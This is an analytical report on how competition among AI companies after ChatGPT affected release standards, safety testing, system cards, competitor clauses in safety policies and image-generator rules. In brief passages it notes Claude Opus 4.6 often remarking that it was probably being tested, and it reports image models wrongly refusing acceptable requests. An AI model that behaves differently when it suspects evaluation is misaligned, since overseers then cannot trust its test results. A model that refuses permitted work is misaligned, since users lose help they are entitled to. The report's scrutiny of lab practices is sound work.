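In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red". The company's whole agenda changed within nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted AI products ready immediately. He relied on Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who reviewed the safety of the company's products. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, later told her staff what Walker had said to the council: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

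Google also moved people to the new work, including some from its Trust and Safety department, as Grant and Metz reported.

Google's message to its staff at large was more cautious. At a company meeting that same month, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that Google had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean added that Google wanted to put such models into real products. The two messages are compatible if Google had decided to release a chatbot but had not yet decided how good it had to be.

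Google then lowered that bar. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, is the most specific evidence. Google scored products on how ready they were for release. In December, Gennai told her group that products would still need 100 percent on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99 percent. Employees also said the company's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

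Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after the "demoralizing" demonstration. Later that month, while competing with Google, Microsoft put new limits on Bing because users had reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers (Pixel Envy, *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*).

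Google's testers had found worse problems than the one in the advertisement. One wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another thought its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed this recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

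Gennai disputes this account. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had added risks to their list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders then made the decision. Both sides agree that Google's reviewers had doubts and that Google launched the product anyway. If Gennai is right, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' say over the launch as well as lowering the public's expectations.

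The reports rely heavily on unnamed employees, and people who lose an argument inside a company have more reason to talk to the press than those who win it. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, testified at the company's antitrust trial that it hadn't rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reported her testimony with open disbelief. Even if she is right about Microsoft, Google could have been hurrying because of ChatGPT. An employee working on AI told Fortune in February 2023 that Google had accelerated its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

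Microsoft's push to adopt the technology began before ChatGPT launched. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Staff had raised concerns about a planned chatbot that spring, and in October the company moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups. ChatGPT probably added urgency to this existing plan. The Microsoft executive Sam Schillace defended the plan in an email that The New York Times saw, writing that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later.

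### Was it coming anyway?

In the autumn of 2025, Pichai said that Google would probably have released a chatbot without the push from ChatGPT, "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that the product "still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT. Google had held back this kind of product since 2020, and in March 2023 its own reviewers still thought Bard wasn't ready, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI's launch barely moved the date. Yet that would follow if Pichai meant that Google would have released its chatbot a few months after November 2022 anyway.

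Google co-founder Sergey Brin remembers more reluctance. At Stanford University in December 2025, he said that "we for sure messed up" by investing too little in AI about eight years earlier (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say "dumb things". Both men were looking back after three years, and Pichai, who was in charge in 2022, has more reason than Brin to say that the company was nearly ready. Brin's version fits Google's record better, and it suggests that without ChatGPT's launch Google might have waited much longer than a few months.

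Microsoft had been planning its chatbot since at least the spring of 2022, so it would probably have launched one in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Google would then have faced a chatbot inside a rival search engine, which is a more direct threat to its business than a separate website. On this reasoning, the largest companies would have released chatbots anyway, and ChatGPT's launch led them to do so months, perhaps a year, earlier.

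OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned ChatGPT's launch as a bold break with the norm. Nick Turley, who leads work on ChatGPT, recalled on the company's podcast in 2025 that the team had meant to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5" until they decided late on to simplify the name. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried the release because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, work on Claude sped up ChatGPT's release even though Anthropic had kept Claude private.

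Google's standards for releasing products changed more clearly than its release dates did. A company that launches in its own time can keep its fairness threshold at 99 percent and loses little by following a reviewer's recommendation to wait. Bing would probably have put Google under the same pressure a few months later, so rivalry in general seems to have lowered the standards, with ChatGPT as the immediate trigger.

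Google also became more secretive about its research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that after the code red, language model researchers found it harder to get approval to publish, and senior staff put some papers through repeated, intense reviews. This changed what Google released, not only when. Google had published the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals depend on, but outsiders can't check or build on work that a company keeps to itself. Competition after ChatGPT's launch made Google less willing to publish research and also less careful about releasing products.

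Meta reacted differently. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, it released its Llama language model more cautiously than it had released Galactica, requiring researchers to apply for access. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said this was because people had attacked the company so fiercely over Galactica. Someone leaked Llama's weights about a week later. Meta's main business was social media, which chatbots didn't threaten as directly as they threatened search.

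### Anthropic's moving line

Anthropic gave the plainest account of how a rival's release affected its own. In its March 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it had started to release Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

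A developer that follows this rule never has to lower its own standard. It releases a model only once other companies' products make that model look ordinary. By that measure, ChatGPT changed only the timing of Anthropic's release of Claude. But the best publicly available model almost never gets worse, so each release by a rival permanently allows the cautious developer another release. Companies without such a rule therefore end up setting the pace of its releases.

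The rule also left room for judgement, since the gap could shrink without closing. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its competitors' best models. The company had gone from following to leading within a year of explaining why it had held Claude back. People who followed Anthropic have argued ever since about whether it had promised not to push the frontier forward, and some former supporters felt misled.

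OpenAI never withdrew ChatGPT, so its rivals remained under pressure. In 2024 Google's AI-written search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks, which suggests that Google still tolerated errors, but by then it also had more competitors. When OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, it was the one responding to Google. By June 2026, in the interview that McDowell published, Hassabis was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. The fourth condition is still "not shown" for chatbots.

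### Face search and voice cloning

Large companies don't always follow when a small one breaks a norm. Google had built the technology to identify people from photographs by 2011, when its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had decided not to release it. PimEyes, a Polish start-up founded in 2017, let anyone upload a picture of a face and search the web for others of the same person. In January 2020 the public learned that Clearview AI, an American company, had collected billions of photographs from websites and sold a similar service to the police.

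Google responded to Clearview's face search engine with a letter demanding that it stop taking images from YouTube. Facebook, which had used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs, shut that system down in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data. By the end of 2025, eight years after PimEyes appeared, Google still offered no general search for strangers' faces. PimEyes and Clearview remained in business, which showed that such a product could survive, but the largest companies had not copied it.

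Voice cloning falls between face search and chat. ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its voice tools to the public in January 2023. Within days, people were using them to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily. In late 2022, OpenAI had developed a similar system, Voice Engine, which needed only a 15-second recording of someone's voice. OpenAI described it publicly in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners. By the end of 2025 it was offering custom voices to approved customers, who had to supply the speaker's recorded consent.

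OpenAI, which had broken the norm on chatbots, kept to a stricter norm on voices for at least three years, while a smaller company built a large business without following that norm. A company's general attitude to risk can't explain the difference, since OpenAI made both choices at almost the same time.

Lost revenue explains some of the difference between these cases. A good chatbot could replace much of what people used Google Search for, whereas PimEyes took almost no business from Google. ElevenLabs competed with only a small part of what OpenAI sold. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, Google stood to lose far more revenue by holding back alone in chat than in face search, where it would lose almost none.

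These products also harm different people. A chatbot's wrong answer usually harms the person who chose to use it after reading a warning that it makes mistakes, though a false claim about someone else is an exception. A face search harms the person in the photograph, who never agreed to it and may be able to sue. Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, so every large company with users in Illinois could see what a mistake might cost. A cloned voice also belongs to an identifiable person, and an impostor can use it to steal from banks and families.

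The large companies also drew different lessons from the small companies' launches. Pichai said in 2025 that he was excited when ChatGPT came out because he "knew the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT*. Google had feared for its reputation, but millions of people were happily using ChatGPT even though it made things up. Clearview's exposure, by contrast, led to lawsuits and investigations, which confirmed Google's fears about face search.

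Google learned from ChatGPT's popularity that the public would put up with a chatbot's errors. This isn't the kind of learning that defenders of early release have in mind, because it reveals little about how much harm those errors would do. Public tolerance can be a poor guide to harm, as Galactica shows. People rejected it in the same month that they embraced ChatGPT, though both chatbots were unreliable.

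Face recognition may yet provide a better test. According to press reports in 2025, Meta was working on it again, this time for smart glasses that could tell the wearer who someone is. If such glasses sold well and brought no expensive lawsuits, other makers of smart glasses would have the same reasons to follow that Google had in December 2022. If they still held back, lost sales and legal risk wouldn't fully explain why they have kept face search off their products for so long.

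## Whether safety testing shrinks when a rival ships

Google lowered its standard for releasing Bard within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. If AI companies usually respond to competition that way, we would expect them to spend less time testing their models too. OpenAI seems to have cut its testing sharply between 2023 and 2025, but it is much less clear that a rival's release was the reason.

### From six months to a few days

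In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and also described less thorough testing with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but now gave some less than a week. One tester called this "reckless", and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the remark.

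Other outlets carried the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times. The story therefore rests on one investigation with eight unnamed sources, which is decent evidence about OpenAI but none about other companies.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent those six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it, while o3, the model it was about to release in April 2025, succeeded a reasoning model it had already tested. OpenAI explained the change in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it updated four days after the newspaper's report. OpenAI said advances in reasoning had let it improve its models with less new training, so it was releasing them more often and wanted tests that could keep up.

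Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing and now releases ten a year after one week each. Testing per release has fallen by 96 percent, but total testing per year has fallen from 26 weeks to 10, which is still a large cut of about 62 percent. How much the cut matters depends on how different each model is from the one before.

Accounts from outside evaluators are less dramatic. METR, a non-profit tester, had about three weeks with o3 before its release, though others had a few days if the Financial Times was right. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often publishes what it tested but not how many days it had. Its reports on two models from late 2024 mention only a limited period.

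Only scattered figures exist for 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the public release. OpenAI spent longer testing Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by 10 August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. More than three weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*.

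This evidence doesn't form a time series, because developers don't routinely publish when testing began and ended or how many people took part. An evaluator may also have spent its three weeks testing an earlier version of the model than the one released to the public. Outsiders have hardly any figures for Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

So the four-part test for a ratchet can't be carried past its early steps. The old standard is how one company tested one model. The reports attribute the cut in testing to competition with Google, Meta and xAI in general, not to any particular release. Nobody can tell whether those rivals cut their own testing in response, or had ever tested for as long.

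### Shorter, fewer or weaker

A short test can be a good one if enough people work on it. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months in. Suppose, for illustration, that testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability and are equally likely to find it on any given day. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is

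1 − e^(−*t*/60)

The chance is about 95 percent after 180 days and 11 percent after 7. Ten times as many testers, working independently, would do the equivalent of 70 days of testing in a week, raising the chance to 69 percent. Extra staff can make up for much of the lost time, but the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut resources as well.

OpenAI's framework separates automated tests, which every covered model has to take, from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies in biology and long sessions with human experts. Some of this deeper work can't be sped up by adding people. If a model stays below the warning level on the automated tests, OpenAI's safety advisers can order a deep dive, but they may instead recommend no further action. A model can therefore go from training to release in days without anyone skipping a required step.

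Whether it is safe to rely on automated tests depends on how well they predict what a deep dive would find. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check this. It ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that was below the High danger level, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that under the same update the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company now handles persuasion through its usage rules and still studies it, but a bad result no longer triggers the framework's safeguards. This change reduces the scope of testing, which would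 not show up in a count of days spent testing.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval its policy required between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. Its case is fairly convincing because it also published what was wrong with the tests. Some had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task many times and counting its best answer, and such tests underestimate the danger however long they last.

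Apollo ran into another limit with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output mentioned very often that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's real behaviour without substantial new experiments, so twelve more days of the same tests would have been little use.

### Three models without system cards

Outsiders can judge testing only if the developer describes it. In 2023 the leading American AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In 2025 three developers released prominent models without a system card.

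| Model | Public release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short model card on 16 April, 22 days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A model card on 20 August, 42 days later |

Google said it hadn't published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was still experimental, the label it had used for Bard two years earlier. Anyone could use the model, so the label didn't change what could go wrong. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. xAI published no safety results when it released Grok 4, which it presented as the world's most intelligent model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, though they rarely criticise competitors in public.

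The three lapses in under four months may show that the norm of publishing safety documents loosened, but only partly and briefly. Each company had its own reason, which makes it less likely that one copied another. OpenAI published a full system card for o3 two days after releasing GPT-4.1 without one, and Anthropic published a long one with Claude Opus 4 in May. Google and xAI eventually produced their documents, perhaps because of the criticism.

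On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic argued that such insiders were not a major part of the relevant risk. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, thought the change came "just in time" for the company to comply on paper. If he is right, the pressure came from Anthropic's own launch date and did not require a rival's release that week, though a competitor may have influenced the date.

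### When publication became a duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

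SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, a calculation determines whether a model qualifies, though the company still holds the figures needed to do it. Calling a model "experimental" is also a weaker excuse once the public can use it.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with binding rules in the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter report a model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, normally before they put the model on the European market. The public may get only a summary of the report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

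These rules remove one competitive reason for not reporting, because a company's rivals have to write reports too. They have much less effect on how long companies test. A developer that tests for three days and honestly reports it has met California's publication requirement.

Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, proposed a "minimum testing period" for leading models. This would reduce the incentive to cut corners, but Qi's result on mandatory waiting periods suggests that the period should also include time for developers to fix the problems testers find.

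Companies have also begun to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. According to that document, the company's Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls it weaker than Anthropic's main policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company with two documents can loosen the more ambitious one without changing the one the law requires, so the law protects only the lower standard.

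Documentation improved in some ways in 2026. Since February, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models, whereas a system card covers a single release. By the summer it had also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version and to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, approve the outside reviewers. But it guaranteed fewer employees access to the unredacted reports. In February, all staff with regular clearance were to see them. The later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* guarantees access to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version.

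More documentation doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. But an outsider could make that criticism only because there was a report to read, and Grok 4 had none on the day it came out.

### What the competitor clauses permit

Developers may cut testing without announcing it, but several have stated in advance that they could lower their safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. These clauses differ widely in what triggers them and what the company must then do.

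| Policy | What sets the clause off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
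| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one relevant rival lacks strong safeguards | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and the Trust if rivals' risks play a major role |

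Google DeepMind's provision is the loosest. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. Google's own adoption may depend on what the others do. The provision sets no test for when enough developers have fallen short, and Google doesn't have to announce when it relies on the provision.

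OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. It applies only to models rated High, which significantly increase an existing danger, or Critical, which create a new kind of danger. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only in the capability area where the rival's release was careless, so carelessness about cybersecurity risks wouldn't excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. It must also share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

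That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it compares OpenAI with a company that has just failed to protect its model. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and the rival at 10, OpenAI could drop to 11 and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully would prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement. It can also reach that conclusion more easily once the rival's model has raised the risk for everyone.

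A less noticed passage in the same framework may matter more than its competitor clause. Whenever OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether the safeguards for a dangerous model are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce when a rival's model changed the decision. A competitor's low standard could therefore influence the outcome without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause.

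(The framework guards against this better when it measures danger. To decide whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. A rival's later release can't move that baseline.)

Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception for rivals' behaviour, which grew with each rewrite of the policy. In 2023 the exception covered something close to a world emergency. By early 2025 an ordinary competitor with inadequate safeguards was enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced that commitment with one to delay only in two situations.

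Anthropic will delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until it can too. "Highly capable" is a high bar. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

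Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case, where such a promise would set it back most. The gap is wide because the second commitment applies only if every competitor is careful. If five competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

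Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including the classifiers against biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It later added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two commitments don't cover. This addition is a statement of intent and doesn't change the "significant lead" wording.

### Has anyone used a clause?

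No developer appears to have publicly invoked its competitor clause by December 2026. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, since it would have to announce doing so, but it is almost no evidence about whether Google DeepMind has used its own.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards rather than loosening them to compete with Anthropic, which already had a powerful hacking model. OpenAI's own model, Astra, was close to the Critical level at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and added monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company saw the changes as part of a wider tightening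 and not only a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's case is odder because it loosened its standard when it expected a rival to break one, not after a rival already had. It gave up its general commitment to pause because other developers might push ahead without strong safeguards, yet it wrote in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". The four-part test doesn't cover this case, since there is no trigger that could later disappear. If no developer pushes ahead this way, no particular event will prompt Anthropic to restore the old commitment.

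### Does a lone pause reduce the risk?

Anthropic's defence is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. The developer that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research on the most powerful models and to influence policy. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could therefore leave the world less safe.

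Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. He also admits that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. His readers argued over an earlier text, which promised to delay AI development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The text didn't mention pausing alone, but one reader thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying.

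Anthropic's influence on its rivals counts both for and against the defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how the race to the top works in recruitment. When a new employee has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a good example influences rivals that much, a company that drops a commitment should expect them to notice that too.

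Amodei answers that Anthropic has more influence on the other companies when it leads, so it shouldn't fall far behind. But he concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to speed up the race to stay first. Mowshowitz, who wrote the essay, also thinks the standard Anthropic is setting is far too low. The disagreement is essentially about how much influence a company loses when it slips from first place to second, and neither man offers a measurement of that.

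The defence is also a much stronger argument against a long halt in development than against a longer test before release. A company that holds back a finished model for another month can go on studying it and training the next one. It loses some revenue and perhaps some customers, but keeps its place in safety research. So Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, even if correct, doesn't justify cutting a month of testing to a week.

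In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though no safety incident had forced it to. The delay is a small test of Anthropic's earlier argument against pausing alone. If its competitors use those weeks to pull ahead and Anthropic loses influence as a result, that argument will look stronger.

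## Whether image and video rules settle at the most permissive rival's level

If competition lowers every company's standards to those of the least strict, the effect should appear in the rules for image generators. Outsiders can rarely tell how long a company tested a model, but anyone with an account can see what its image generator refuses to draw, and can take the same request to a rival within a minute. Since 2022, several large companies have loosened their rules on public figures. Most have kept their rules on sexual images and on children, and some that loosened their rules on copyright soon tightened them again.

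### Faces and waiting lists in 2022

In the spring of 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. The company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). DALL-E 2 rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces. To guard against deception, it also rejected attempts to create the likeness of a public figure, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. Google was stricter with its own generator, Imagen, which it announced in May without releasing the code or a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and biases in the training data.

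Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The program included a filter for sexual images, but anyone running it on their own computer could switch the filter off. About four weeks later, OpenAI began letting DALL-E users upload and edit faces, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported. OpenAI dropped DALL-E's waiting list on 28 September.

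The timing suggests that Stable Diffusion pressured OpenAI into the change, and *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) puts it in the context of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney, which had opened its generator to the public in July. OpenAI gave other reasons. It told customers that many of them missed the feature and that better safeguards had reduced the potential for harm, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Expands DALL-E 2 Functionality with Facial Uploads* (2022), which adds that customers had complained of overzealous policing. OpenAI similarly said it was ending the waiting list because it had made its filters more robust (VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API*).

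OpenAI would probably have dropped the waiting list anyway. Over the summer it had opened a paid test version that let it admit more than a million people, and by late September it had 1.5 million active users. Stable Diffusion may have led OpenAI to drop the list weeks earlier. OpenAI is more likely to have copied Stable Diffusion on the rule about faces, because it had not been relaxing that rule gradually.

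The most permissive product on the market does not seem to have set the rules at OpenAI or Google. From August 2022, anyone with a good graphics card could make a fake photograph of a president, but OpenAI kept its ban on public figures and tried to block such pictures in its DALL-E models for another 31 months, until March 2025. Google took more than a year to offer the public any general image generator.

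Even Stability AI became stricter for a while. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on pictures filtered to remove sexual material. Users complained that the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a milder filter. As with the return of GPT-4o in 2025, the pressure came from people who preferred the company's own earlier model.

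### Gemini's pause and Grok-2

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Gemini had been adding racial diversity where it made no historical sense, for instance in pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google adopted this strict rule to fix an embarrassing fault and said from the start that it would bring the feature back.

xAI released Grok-2 that August, with an image generator supplied by the German start-up Black Forest Labs. It had few limits on public figures or cartoon characters, and users quickly produced fake pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Two weeks later Google began restoring pictures of people, at first for paying customers. That looks like a response to xAI only if one ignores the rules Google attached. Gemini still refused to make photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or very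 violent or sexual scenes.

Google loosened its rules more noticeably in 2025. Its Nano Banana image models, which it began releasing that August, let people edit photographs of themselves and others and create images of many well-known people. OpenAI had changed its own rules in March, leaving Google with two permissive rivals instead of one.

### OpenAI's reasons for allowing more

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. The company set out the rules in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). ChatGPT would now draw adult public figures unless they asked to be left out, but would still refuse some images of them, such as erotic or hateful ones. OpenAI was also more permissive about borderline violent or abusive images than it had been with DALL-E, and allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings.

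Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the changes that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm, and argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. So OpenAI would let people decide for themselves whether ChatGPT could depict them, instead of judging which public figures were important enough to protect.

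Jang's best examples are small edits that ChatGPT used to refuse, such as making someone in a picture look heavier or giving them more Asian-looking eyes. OpenAI had meant to avoid offence, but the refusals implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. Jang also argued that companies notice the harm a feature might do much more readily than the jokes, lessons and ordinary pleasures people lose when a company forbids it. She thought it was a mistake to ask whether better memes are worth the risk of an insult, because that question weighs every minor benefit against a hypothetical worst case.

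She expected some people to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and she thought this was unfair to the team's work. The programmer Simon Willison called the changes a "notable relaxation" but found her point about employees' judgement persuasive (Willison (2025)).

This is the argument for iterative deployment applied to pictures, and some of it is convincing. But the benefits she describes are no better measured than the harms, and her post gives no figures for either. The opt-out also leaves it to the people depicted to object. A film star has an agent who can find the form, but a town councillor who has just become a joke online may never hear of it.

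Her claim that better technical tools allowed looser rules is easier to check, because OpenAI published test results. On 1,266 prompts about violent, abusive or hateful images, written with human testers, the filters alone let ChatGPT produce a forbidden image 8.6 percent of the time and wrongly refused 8.3 percent of acceptable requests. When the chatbot itself could also refuse, forbidden images fell to 4.8 percent, but wrongful refusals rose to 20.5 percent. The filters were good enough to make a narrower rule workable, but they were not precise.

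OpenAI accepted a high rate of mistakes about adults in order to protect children. At launch it did not let users edit realistic photographs of children, and it used a classifier to identify them. In OpenAI's test, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the photorealistic children but only about 78 percent of the photorealistic adults, because the company had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. If the same error rate held in use, roughly one adult in five would have had trouble editing a picture of themselves. Jang said OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved minors.

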